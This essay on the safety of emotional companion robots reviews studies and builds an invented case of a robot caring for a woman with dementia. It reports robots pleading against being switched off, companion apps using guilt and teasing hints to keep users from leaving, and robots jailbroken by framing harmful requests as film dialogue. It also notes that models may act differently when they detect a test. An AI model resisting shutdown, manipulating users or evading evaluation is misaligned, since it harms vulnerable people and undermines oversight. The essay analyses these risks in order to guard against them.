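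A voice over a loudspeaker then told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again". Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they did not want to act against its will, and some gave more than one reason.

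The chatty manner made no significant difference to how many people left the robot on. It did make them like the robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards. The people who switched the robot off hesitated for these average times:

| Robot's manner | Robot begged | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

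People hesitated longest to switch off a robot that had shown no personality and then suddenly pleaded to stay on, saying it was afraid. Horstmann and colleagues think the plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. The hesitation may therefore reflect confusion as much as sympathy. The plea did not measurably delay people who already disliked robots.

An older experiment, described in IEEE Spectrum, found a larger role for personality. People played a game with a robot and then heard that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. They hesitated almost three times as long to switch it off if it had been intelligent and agreeable during the game. The robot always begged for its life, so this experiment, unlike Horstmann's, can't show what the begging added.

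Horstmann's robot both asked to stay on and expressed fear. A robot that calmly asked to stay on while it finished saving its data might have persuaded just as many people, and only a comparison with such a robot would isolate the effect of emotion. The participants also had no particular reason to switch the robot off. Someone whose robot was mishandling a knife would probably be less willing to leave it on, although an owner who had lived with it for a year might be more willing than a student who had known it for ten minutes.

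Instructions from another person can outweigh sympathy for a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which every participant obeyed instructions to give a robot what they believed was the maximum electric shock, although many were uncomfortable. In another study, everyone smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to.

The experiments give good evidence that a plea can stop some people from switching off a harmless robot, but they do not test whether a plea would also work for a dangerous one. Makers could easily avoid the problem by never letting a robot object to being switched off. The same rule should apply to the one-touch switch for emotional mode that China proposes, since an owner may be reluctant to press it if the robot pleads.

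### In the room or on a screen

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots in the room with robots or animated characters on a screen. Robots in the room were more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively and performed tasks better with them. But people responded in much the same way to a robot and an animated character when both appeared on a screen. Li therefore attributed the difference to the robot's presence in the room rather than to its body alone.

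The review counted the effects in each direction but didn't calculate their average size, so it doesn't show how much more persuasive a robot in the room would be. The size may depend on what the robot asks for. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on live video. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases, but were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was in the room.

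A later review, *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), reports more mixed results. One experiment found that children felt significantly more empathy for a physical robot than for the same robot on a screen. Of these results, this comes closest to showing that a body strengthens an emotional response. Other studies found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual version, or between a robot and a smart speaker. In one longer study, people trusted the robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones, so a single laboratory session may miss part of the effect.

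Most of these experiments came before robots that could hold an open conversation. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested one that could. For two weeks, 26 university students did daily exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen used Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover, and twelve used a chatbot. Both ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Blossom moved its head as it spoke and made slow movements like breathing while it listened.

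The researchers counted the replies in which students revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions. The share of such replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot, but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they disclosed plain facts about themselves.

This study is some of the best evidence that a body matters for a machine run by a language model, because it took place where the students lived and lasted longer than a single session. But with only 26 people, one or two unusually open students could shift the averages. The robot's spoken voice may also have contributed to the students' openness. Therapists hope for greater openness, so the result is not evidence of harm. Openness would become a safety problem if the robot used what people told it to keep them talking, or passed that information on to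 its maker.

### Companions without bodies

Much larger studies of chatbots show what words and voices can do without a body. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

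Among people who had spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than users of text. Users of the engaging voice were the least dependent of the three groups, which suggests that emotional expression does not always increase dependence. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of topic, but less dependent.

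These advantages shrank or disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Across all the groups, heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

The comparison also leaves out one way an expressive voice could cause harm. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes with text. If an engaging voice leads people to talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, comparing people with equal talking time will miss that effect. Measuring it would require comparing the whole groups without adjusting for time.

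The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. Someone who lives alone could easily spend more time than that with a home robot in a single morning.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that people often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, especially after long conversations. This gives a company a signal that the user is about to leave. They then tested six popular companion apps in 1,200 conversations, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to play a user who chatted briefly and said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at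 something the user would miss, or describing itself as physically holding the user back.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The absolute increase may be small, since staying for 42 seconds instead of three is also a 14-times increase. People stayed out of curiosity or because they were angry and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

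The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. Supporters of relying on product-safety law and the market could argue from this that customers will punish manipulative companies. But needy and coercive messages hurt companies most, so competition might eliminate those and leave the teasing hints.

A robot that runs the same kind of language model can say the same sentences, so makers already have good reason to test what their robots say when someone leaves. It is less clear how much people would resist. A user can close an app, but a robot may follow its owner to the door and be waiting in the hall when she gets home. Its presence could add to the pressure, or the owner could get used to it and stop listening. Neither chatbot study measured these effects or whether people notice a machine's physical mistakes less when it is warm towards them.

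### Whether a chatbot invites more projection

段 and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, think companions without bodies may be more seductive than robots. They reason that a chatbot leaves more to the imagination, responds patiently to every emotional need and never runs into the frictions of the physical world, while most current robots still look and move very differently from people. They think a body mainly adds a constant presence in the home, where the robot can also record private spaces.

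*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) cites research in which people called chatbots friends, told them more over months and grieved when they lost them. It also cites a study in which having a body made a robot feel more like company when people could touch it, but had no effect or even a negative one when they could not. A robot that looks huggable but isn't may disappoint people.

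Li's review and the Blossom study suggest the opposite, but they measured persuasion, liking and disclosure, not dependence, so Han Kun's claim remains largely untested. Khan and Blagrove predict that a chatbot, an animated character and a robot that offers no physical contact will affect a person's stress and other bodily states in the same ways. A robot that people can touch should differ only in effects that depend on contact, such as those of warmth. If Khan and Blagrove are right, the important difference is whether people can touch the machine, and PARO would belong in a different group from a humanoid that offers no physical contact.

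A study to settle this would give everyone the same language model, with the same voice and the same ability to remember past conversations. Researchers would randomly assign adults who live alone to a phone, an animated face on a tablet, a robot they could not touch or a robot they could hold. Half of each group would get a companion with a warm manner and half one with a plain manner. After six months, the researchers would measure how much time people spent with friends, how they coped with a week without the companion, and whether they would swap it for an identical one with no memory of them. They could also stage harmless mistakes by the companion and count how many the users noticed.

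The study would have to be far larger than earlier ones, such as Blossom's trial, which had 26 participants. If 10% of phone users and 15% of robot users became dependent, researchers would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To test whether a body strengthens the effect of a warm manner, they would need four groups and about 5,500 people in total, assuming an effect of the same size.

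### How strong the evidence of attachment is

Khan and Blagrove argue that most studies have not tested whether people bond with robots, though researchers often say that people do. In psychology, someone is attached to a partner if they seek that partner out when distressed and explore more confidently when the partner is near. Khan and Blagrove treat an affective social bond as a different kind of tie, not a weaker form of attachment. To have such a bond, a person must prefer the partner to a similar one, and the partner's presence must measurably affect the person's body, for example by reducing stress hormones.

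They applied these definitions to a sample of published studies and found none that had established both conditions for a bond, and none that had established an attachment. Some studies that used the word "bonding" had observed people for only one session. In one, a robot gave two speeches of less than three minutes each, and 16 people were then asked whether they had felt a bond with it.

Self-reports can mislead as well. In *Who will you imitate?*, a study of an imitation game at a school, participants said they had copied a robot's odd movements more than the video showed. The researchers suspect that participants gave the answer they thought was right.

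The best evidence that people care about one particular robot comes from owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, who paid an independent firm to repair their own dog when they could have had a working replacement. In another study, 18 of 19 families still had the same robot four years after a six-month trial, although people also keep old toys they no longer use. Children in a third study touched a robot more while separated from a parent, as they might if it comforted them, but the researchers did not offer them a second robot, so the study doesn't show whether they preferred that particular one.

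Most of the gaps exist because nobody has run the tests, not because people or robots failed them. The premise that owners grow attached is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the studies' titles suggest.

### When the robot stops working

There is more evidence about what happens when people lose an artificial companion, because companies close services and change products whether or not anyone has planned a study. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. It made Moxie, a $799 robot with an animated face that talked with children aged about five to ten and helped them practise social skills. Moxie relied on the company's servers, so families faced losing robots that were in working order. Some parents posted videos of their children crying. The company gave families a letter to help them explain the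 loss, and later offered software that let technically skilled owners keep the robot running.

The videos are evidence of distress, but they can't show how many children were upset or for how long. Children also cry over lost toys and pets that move away, and many recover quickly. Research on adults who lost chatbot companions suggests the harm can be more serious. Khan and Blagrove cite reports of grief comparable to bereavement, and De Freitas and colleagues describe similar reactions when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, even though the app still worked.

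Khan and Blagrove explain why such a loss can be especially hard. It is sudden, affects every user at once, and allows no gradual parting or hope of reunion. A new robot of the same model may not help if the owner was attached to the one they shared a history with. Other people may also find the grief silly, so owners hide it, and companies never learn how much harm they have caused.

They argue for continuity and do not call for a ban on companion robots. They point out that no law requires a company to keep an old companion running or to give notice in proportion to how long people have had it. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to move their data to another provider, which could let a new robot keep the old one's memories. Copying a robot's memories would be much easier than copying its manner when its behaviour comes from one particular model.

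People's attachment to a robot complicates safety measures. If a robot turns out to be dangerous, its maker may have to recall it, and losing it could hurt people most in the homes where it has been longest. A maker that expects recalls therefore has a reason to limit attachment early on.

It also restricts how researchers can test for dependence. A planned week without the robot is a good test for adults who can consent to it. But Khan and Blagrove strongly oppose deliberately separating children or care-home residents from a robot for research, and would rather study interruptions that happen anyway. Researchers can study a shutdown like Moxie's in this way if they have measured the children's wellbeing beforehand.

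### Whether a known simulation can deceive

Most buyers of a companion robot know that it is a machine. Some argue that a display of emotion does not deceive people who know this, any more than an actor's tears deceive an audience. On this view, honest labelling is the main remedy for deception. 段 and colleagues write that people who clearly know they are dealing with a machine are much less likely to become emotionally dependent on it, but the paper cites no study to support this.

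The other side replies that people respond to social signals whatever they believe. Horstmann and colleagues draw on the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines because, for most of human history, only humans gave such signals. If the theory is right, a label would correct a user's beliefs without changing her behaviour. The users who grieved for their chatbots had downloaded them from app stores, so most presumably knew the chatbots were software.

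Vollmer's adults gave in to human peers but not to robots, which is a problem for the automatic theory. People can evidently resist some social signals from machines, although a wrong answer about a line is much easier to resist than a robot saying it is frightened. A variation on Horstmann's experiment could help decide the issue. Before the robot begs, the researchers would tell half the participants that a programmer wrote the plea and that the robot says it to everyone. If those participants left the robot on as often as the others did, labels would offer little protection against this kind of appeal.

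Emotional expressions call for a response as well as showing a feeling. A sad face is a request for comfort, and an angry one is a warning to back off. Díaz and Blatter argue in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions* that a real emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient to give anyone a reason to respond. A child in a tantrum over sweets is really angry, but a parent need not give in. If a robot always frowns before it attacks, people should back away when it frowns, whether or not it feels anything.

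On this account, a robot's expression matters because of what reliably goes along with it, and designers can test for that. If a robot looks worried whenever its camera can't make out the surface of a table, its owner has good reason to check the table, even though she knows the worry is simulated. If it smiles no matter what happens to a glass, the smile misleads her about the glass, and telling her that robots have no feelings will not correct that mistake.

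The test is harder to apply to a robot that looks sad when its owner leaves. The robot appears to want her to stay and comfort it, but if it feels and needs nothing, there is nobody to comfort. She may know this and still stay. Díaz and Blatter allow that an intention to manipulate can be a reason not to respond to an expression, and here the company that profits when she stays would be the one with that intention. An "I am a robot" label does not disclose that motive. Khan and Blagrove think deception is not the most serious problem anyway, because an owner who has never held a false belief about her robot can still come to depend on it and suffer when it stops working.

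## What a safety analysis before release must cover

Experiments on bodies and emotional displays show what robots can do in general. Before selling a robot, its maker has to work out how it could harm the people who live with it and what would prevent each harm. Engineers have several methods for this, but they designed most of them for machines in which people had specified every function. Each method has gaps when a robot has learned its behaviour.

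An invented example shows how the methods work. A company wants to sell a humanoid companion that is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms. It walks, fetches drinks, offers an arm to lean on, chats, estimates its owner's mood from their voice, and shows emotion on its face. A language model on the company's servers plans its actions, and a fast controller inside the robot keeps it upright. The robot will be placed with Ruth, who is 84, has moderate dementia and lives alone in a flat. Her daughter visits most evenings.

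### Listing the hazards

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. For Ruth, these include injury, lasting distress, losing touch with her daughter, and having to leave her home. The analysts then ask which states of the robot and its surroundings could lead to those losses.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machines that learn by trial and error, gives three criteria for a hazard. It must be a state of the whole system rather than a fault in one part, it must lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and it must be a state to prevent rather than one the system needs in order to do its job. The robot losing its balance while Ruth is within reach meets all three. A worn knee motor could cause a hazard, but it doesn't meet the first criterion because it is a fault in one part. Standing next to Ruth doesn't meet the third, because the robot has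 to stand there to offer her an arm.

Analysts also have to decide what to count as part of the system. If they include only the robot, they will overlook an internet failure that leaves Ruth without help, and they may forget that her daughter also gives the robot instructions.

A checklist can suggest hazards that nobody doing the analysis has thought of. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which checks commands given in ordinary language before the robot acts on them. A language model receives the command, a description of the room, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It then fills in a 12-cell grid, looking for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at each of three levels (the task, the surroundings and the user). An operational hazard is a task that exceeds what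 the robot can safely do at that moment.

Suppose Ruth's daughter tells the robot, "Keep Mum in tonight." She wants it to suggest a cup of tea if Ruth tries to go out, and to phone her daughter if that fails. The robot takes it as an order to block the front door. The grid's entry for physical hazards to the user might be that Ruth pushes the robot and falls. The entry for psychological hazards might be her fear of being trapped, and the entry for physical hazards in the surroundings might be a kitchen fire while the robot blocks the only way out.

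The grid covers one command at a time, so it would probably miss emotional dependence, which could develop from hundreds of harmless requests. It also relies on a language model, which may overlook the same hazards as the model that plans the robot's actions.

Feng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of robot safety that developed one after another. Functional safety deals with failed components, physical safety with dangerous contact, and behavioural safety with bad decisions by a machine whose parts all work. They stress that a modern robot needs all three. Their main behavioural risks include malicious prompts and robots that meet a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose, but they do not include people's attachment to robots. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers, mostly on attacks and defences, and concluded that researchers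 had overlooked whether people can trust robots in open-ended interaction. A team of robot engineers may therefore need someone with care experience, such as a dementia nurse, to help list the hazards.

### From failed parts to injuries

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a machine. Engineers list every component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the robot and then to the people near it. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency, and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

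In Ruth's robot, a knee motor could overheat and weaken while she is leaning on the robot's arm. The team might score this 9 for severity, 3 for frequency and 4 for detection, which gives a product of 108. A small motor in the face could also jam and leave the robot with a fixed smile, which might score 2, 4 and 2, for a product of 16. The team would deal with the knee first. A second temperature sensor in the knee might lower the detection score to 2 and the product to 54.

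FMEA suits motors, batteries, brakes and buttons, because engineers know what these parts do and can often measure how frequently they fail. It suits learned systems much less well. Senczyszyn and colleagues explain that FMEA relies on dividing a machine into modules with clear purposes, whereas the learned policy that chooses a robot's actions may work directly from sensor readings. An engineer could add a row for "planner chooses the wrong action", but that row would cover everything from bringing cold tea to blocking the door during a fire, so no single score for severity or frequency would make sense.

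Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident, such as the robot falling on Ruth, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. This makes it better at finding accidents with several causes, but it still works only if engineers can examine the system's parts separately.

### From unsafe commands to their causes

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a paper about a robot that assists with breast scans, explains that many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding these interactions.

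After naming the losses and hazards, analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. In Ruth's flat, the planner sends commands to the balance controller, which drives the motors, while cameras and force sensors report the results. The diagram also includes Ruth and her daughter, because they can instruct the robot and press its stop button, and the company, because it sends software updates.

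The analysts then take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four possibilities, shown here for the command to offer Ruth an arm as she stands up:

- The planner does not give the command, and Ruth reaches for an arm that isn't there.
- The planner gives the command when it is unsafe, for example while the robot is standing on a wet floor.
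- The timing or order is wrong, so the robot offers its arm before it has braced its legs.
- The action lasts too long or ends too soon, so the robot takes its arm away before Ruth has her balance.

Next, they look for causes. The robot might take its arm away early because Ruth's daughter walks in and it turns to greet her. Its vision, balance and friendly greeting would all be working as intended, so an FMEA would have no failed part to start from. In STPA, they turn the discovery into a safety requirement, for example that the robot must not start anything else while its force sensors detect Ruth's weight.

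A new safeguard can introduce new hazards, so *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes repeating the analysis after any change to the controls. For example, a force sensor stuck at a high reading might keep Ruth's robot from moving out of her way when the smoke alarm sounds.

STPA is also hard to apply to learned behaviour. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that it depends on analysts being able to isolate individual commands and the reasons for them. In a learned policy, those reasons are spread across a neural network, and checking every possible action in every possible situation quickly becomes unmanageable.

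One approach is to train the system as a whole but test it in phases. In one demonstration, a drone has to deliver a package in a forest while staying at least 25 centimetres from obstacles. Testers divide its flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then add disturbances to each phase, such as blocking up to half of the sensors' view, delaying the images by up to five frames, or adding wind of up to 40 miles an hour. They use the failures to set limits on where the drone may operate and to change its training.

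The same method could divide a walk with Ruth into approaching her, offering an arm, walking with her, and lowering her into a chair. If the robot walked safely with a third of its camera view covered but stumbled with half covered, the maker could have it stop as soon as it lost a third of its view. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that their method can't guarantee the safety of an arbitrary neural network, and that people still have to interpret the results. The method would also be hard to apply to Ruth's growing attachment, which has no clear phases and may take months to cause harm.

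### Why the body and the emotions need one analysis

Suppose the company has one team analyse the robot's movements and another analyse its emotional displays. The movement team finds a fault that could make the robot keep walking towards Ruth in her chair. The robot starts two metres away and moves at 0.25 metres a second. Ruth wears a stop button around her neck, and the team assumes she will press it within four seconds. The robot would then stop at least one metre from her, so the team accepts the risk.

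The emotion team notices that the robot looks frightened when someone is about to switch it off. The display might make Ruth feel guilty, but the robot stands still throughout the tests, so the team rates the harm as minor.

Neither analysis covers a robot that looks frightened while walking towards Ruth. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people hesitated an average of 14.4 seconds before switching off a businesslike robot that begged to stay on. If Ruth hesitated that long, the robot would reach her after eight seconds, before she had switched it off. The robot in the experiment was harmless, so the figure can only illustrate the problem. Ruth might act faster out of fear or more slowly because of dementia.

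An FMEA would probably miss this hazard, because the face and the stop button both work. STPA can find it if the analysts treat the robot's expression as feedback to the person controlling it. They would then identify Ruth pressing the button too late as the unsafe action and trace it to the frightened face. The company could make the robot's face neutral and silence its voice whenever someone touches the button. It would have to test this change too, since a face that suddenly goes blank might also frighten someone with dementia.

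Other harms also depend on both the robot's body and its emotional expression. If the robot falls, Ruth may be fond enough of it to try to lift its 60 kilograms. The movement team could miss this risk if it considers the fall over once the robot is lying on the floor. Ruth may also come to depend on the robot emotionally as well as practically. If she has relied on its arm for a year to reach the bathroom at night, she may get up and reach for it after the company has shut down its servers, and she could be injured.

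A joint analysis might also reveal benefits. If a robot looked worried whenever its footing was poor, Ruth might wait before taking its arm, provided she understood the expression.

The table below is an illustration for this invented robot, not a standard. A real analysis would cover many more hazards.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Safeguard | Test before release | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
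| The robot falls onto Ruth | It loses its balance while she leans on it | Slow walking, a wide stance and a controlled way to kneel | Introduce faults while a weighted dummy leans on the robot | Ruth may pull on it in ways that nobody tried |
| The robot misreads an instruction | It takes "keep Mum in" as an order to block the door | A ban on standing in exits, and a call to the daughter to confirm | Try many wordings, some of them during a smoke alarm | Other wordings may still mislead it |
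| A display of distress delays the stop | It looks frightened when Ruth reaches for the button | A neutral face, and an automatic stop that doesn't need her | Time volunteers with and without the display during a staged mistake | Volunteers may react differently from someone with dementia |
| Ruth grows dependent | The robot is always available and never impatient | Help to keep up other contacts, and no design goal of longer use | Record visits, calls and mood over several months | Harm may appear after the trial ends |
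| The service suddenly ends | The company closes or its servers fail | Basic functions that work offline, and a funded period of notice | Disconnect the robot in a laboratory and rehearse the handover | Ruth may grieve even if the handover goes well |

### What the standard on emulated empathy asks

Engineering methods help analysts organise emotional hazards but not choose which ones to look for. The *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014-2024), published by the international engineering association IEEE, helps them choose. It sets out guidance and actions for developing, deploying and decommissioning systems that imitate aspects of human empathy.

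According to IEEE's working group, the standard covers systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. It would therefore apply to Ruth's robot both when the robot estimates her mood and when it smiles at her. The standard is meant to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

*Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (Technology and Society, 2021), the working group's account from three years before publication, describes a mix of requirements and tools that developers can use to assess their own products. The group did not want to impose one set of ethics on every situation, but it worried that companies could use vague guidance for "ethical whitewashing".

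In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI products that companies market as companions, assistants or similar partners (IEEE's *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026)). Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises its 29 recommendations, which apply from first concept to decommissioning. Developers should make clear that the system is a machine and does not feel the care it shows. They should not manipulate or flatter people to keep them engaged, and should design the system to protect vulnerable users. The recommendations also cover emotional dependence, intimate data and imitations of people who have died.

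For Ruth's robot, the maker would have to decide how to be honest with someone who may forget the explanation, and what would happen when the service ended. Ben Bland, who chaired the group behind the 2024 standard, worries in Pondering AI's *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland* that people may come to depend on a system with endless patience, and that a shutdown could hurt those who have formed a relationship with it. He likes the idea of letting users choose how emotional a system is, but concedes that this would complicate the design.

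A company can follow the extension's recommendations without proving to anyone else that its robot is safe. McStay (2025), who chaired the group that wrote the 2026 extension, asks in *Emulated Empathy* whether a standard with no legal force of its own can counter risks such as manipulation and detachment from reality. Emotional AI Lab replies that regulators and courts could cite the extension as evidence of what counts as reasonable design.

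A company that follows these standards would still need a joint analysis, because IEEE's two documents concentrate on empathy and ISO 13482 on physical hazards. If the company gave them to separate teams, it could still miss the delayed stop.

### Safeguards that work when the model is wrong

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes why robots need safeguards that limit what they can do regardless of what their AI models output. He and his colleagues tried to manipulate several AI-controlled robots using only text. The robots refused direct commands such as "hit that person", but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device.

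Ruth is unlikely to attack her own robot like this, but the robot could also do harm in response to an innocent request. Barez points out that pouring from a kettle takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He argues that safety should not depend on the AI being right, and suggests a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

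A restricted zone does not have to make the robot stop abruptly. Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) describes control barrier functions, a mathematical method that changes the robot's movement only as much as needed to keep it within its limits. The writer runs a company that sells such software, so he has an interest in promoting it. But his point that sudden stops can cause damage is reasonable, and one could pull Ruth over.

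For example, suppose the robot's hand must stay at least 0.3 metres from Ruth's head. Let *h* be the distance between them minus 0.3 metres. The robot must not let *h* shrink faster than *kh* metres a second, where *k* sets how cautious the robot is. If *k* is 1, the hand may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second when it is 0.8 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres a second when it is 0.4 metres away. At 0.3 metres, it may come no closer. If Ruth leans forward, the robot may have to pull its hand back.

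The rule would also stop the robot from holding a cup to her lips. The maker could allow a slow, gentle approach for that task, but the zone would then protect her less. The zone works only if the robot knows where her head is. If the planner and the zone rely on the same camera, a blanket over her face would hide it from both. A separate distance sensor would make the safeguard more independent of the planner.

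The safeguard's position in the robot also matters. Feng and colleagues describe attacks that insert commands between the planner and the motors. A check on the planner's output would miss these commands, but a limiter close to the motors could still block a movement that was too fast. They also describe false sensor signals that make a machine brake for an obstacle that isn't there, so even an emergency stop can become a hazard.

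The stop button needs its own wiring and power supply so that it works when the robot's main computer has crashed. But Ruth may forget what the button does or fail to recognise the danger, so the robot should also stop automatically when a separate sensor detects too much force against a person. An automatic stop also avoids the delay caused by a frightened face. Her daughter and other visitors should have their own stop buttons. Because this robot needs its motors to kneel safely, no stop can be fully independent of its balance controller.

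Independent safeguards work best against hazards that someone has foreseen. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that software which overrides unsafe actions handles behaviour its designers did not expect poorly. Emotional dependence also has no equivalent of a restricted zone. A timer could turn off the robot's emotional mode after two hours a day regardless of the model's output, but nobody knows whether two hours is the right limit, and the timer might silence the robot when Ruth was frightened at night. Monitoring the model's functional emotions could provide an extra warning, but engineers would have to interpret the same model whose judgement they doubted.

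### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feng and colleagues list safety cases among the main methods for behavioural safety. The case for Ruth's robot might begin with the claim that the robot is safe enough to live with one adult with moderate dementia, in a flat without stairs, with a visitor every day. The maker would then divide this claim into smaller ones about falls, instructions, stopping, dependence and the end of the service.

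Each claim needs an argument that connects it to evidence. For the delayed stop, the maker might claim that the robot will stop before it reaches Ruth even if she never presses the button. The argument is that a separate sensor will detect her and trigger the brakes. The evidence is 300 trials in which the robot walked towards a seated dummy and stopped every time.

A reviewer should then look for unstated assumptions. If Ruth often sits under a thick blanket and none of the dummies had one, the 300 successes do not support the claim for her home. The maker would have to repeat the trials with blankets or limit the claim. Such gaps are easier to find in an explicit argument than in a long file of test results.

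Confidence in the whole case can be much lower than confidence in its parts. If the case needs all five smaller claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the whole is only about 77% (0.95⁵), assuming the claims are independent. If the same camera failure could defeat several safeguards at once, the claims about those safeguards are not independent, and reviewers cannot simply multiply the figures.

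A safety case is also valid only for a limited time. Its evidence may no longer apply if a software update changes the robot, Ruth's dementia gets worse, she starts to use a wheelchair, or a small grandchild comes to stay. The maker would have to say which changes require a review and who will notice them. In a staged release, the maker would also need a new case at each gate, because each stage brings in different people and homes.

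A company usually wants to sell the robot it has built, so if it writes its own safety case, it may collect favourable evidence and neglect the rest. Independent reviewers can look for counterexamples, but they can't fix a basic weakness in the safety case for a learned system, which is that much of the argument assumes a robot that passed its tests will behave the same way in someone's home.

### What tests can miss

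In 2026, a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Barez notes that it followed a track engineers had mapped in advance, in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. A buyer can't tell from this result whether the robot could cross a room with a rug, a walking stick and a cat on the floor.

Simulated homes have the same problem. Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that a learned policy may behave unexpectedly when its surroundings differ from those in training, and that serious failures may occur in situations it never explored. A simulated resident also does only what its programmers thought of, and they might not think of Ruth hiding the robot's charger, mistaking the robot for her late husband, or taking its hand while it is carrying soup.

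Combinations of ordinary conditions are also hard to test. Suppose testers identify 20 conditions that might matter, each with two options, such as carpet or bare floor and a sad or neutral face. There are more than a million combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years without a break. Engineers often test every *pair* of options instead, which can take as few as eight well-chosen runs. But these tests could miss the delayed stop, which needs at least three conditions at once: a movement fault, a display of distress, and a user who cares enough to hesitate.

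More test runs would help with combinations that testers have thought of, but would help much less if the model could recognise a test and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. cheema also cites a more direct measure, from Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during Anthropic's own tests. In 43% of the records, Anthropic's automated reviewers linked awareness of a test to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The model might have been more careful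 than usual, or it might have taken more risks because it believed that nothing was real.

Monitoring may not reveal the difference. Developers often use a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that report, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

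These results concern software agents, and tests may be easier or harder for robots to detect. A laboratory flat full of cameras and engineers would give Ruth's robot many clues that it was being tested. Testers could hide some of these clues, or compare the robot's behaviour in the laboratory with recordings from homes in a later stage of release. They can be more confident in a mechanical speed limiter, because it works the same way whether or not the model detects a test. This is another reason to put the most important physical limits outside the model.

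Testers also have to keep the test itself from causing harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes some AI tests in 2026 that reached real systems even though developers believed they were contained. Before testing a 60-kilogram robot, engineers should therefore check what it is connected to and whether it can reach anyone, without relying on what they have told the model about its surroundings.

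## What staged release can and cannot show

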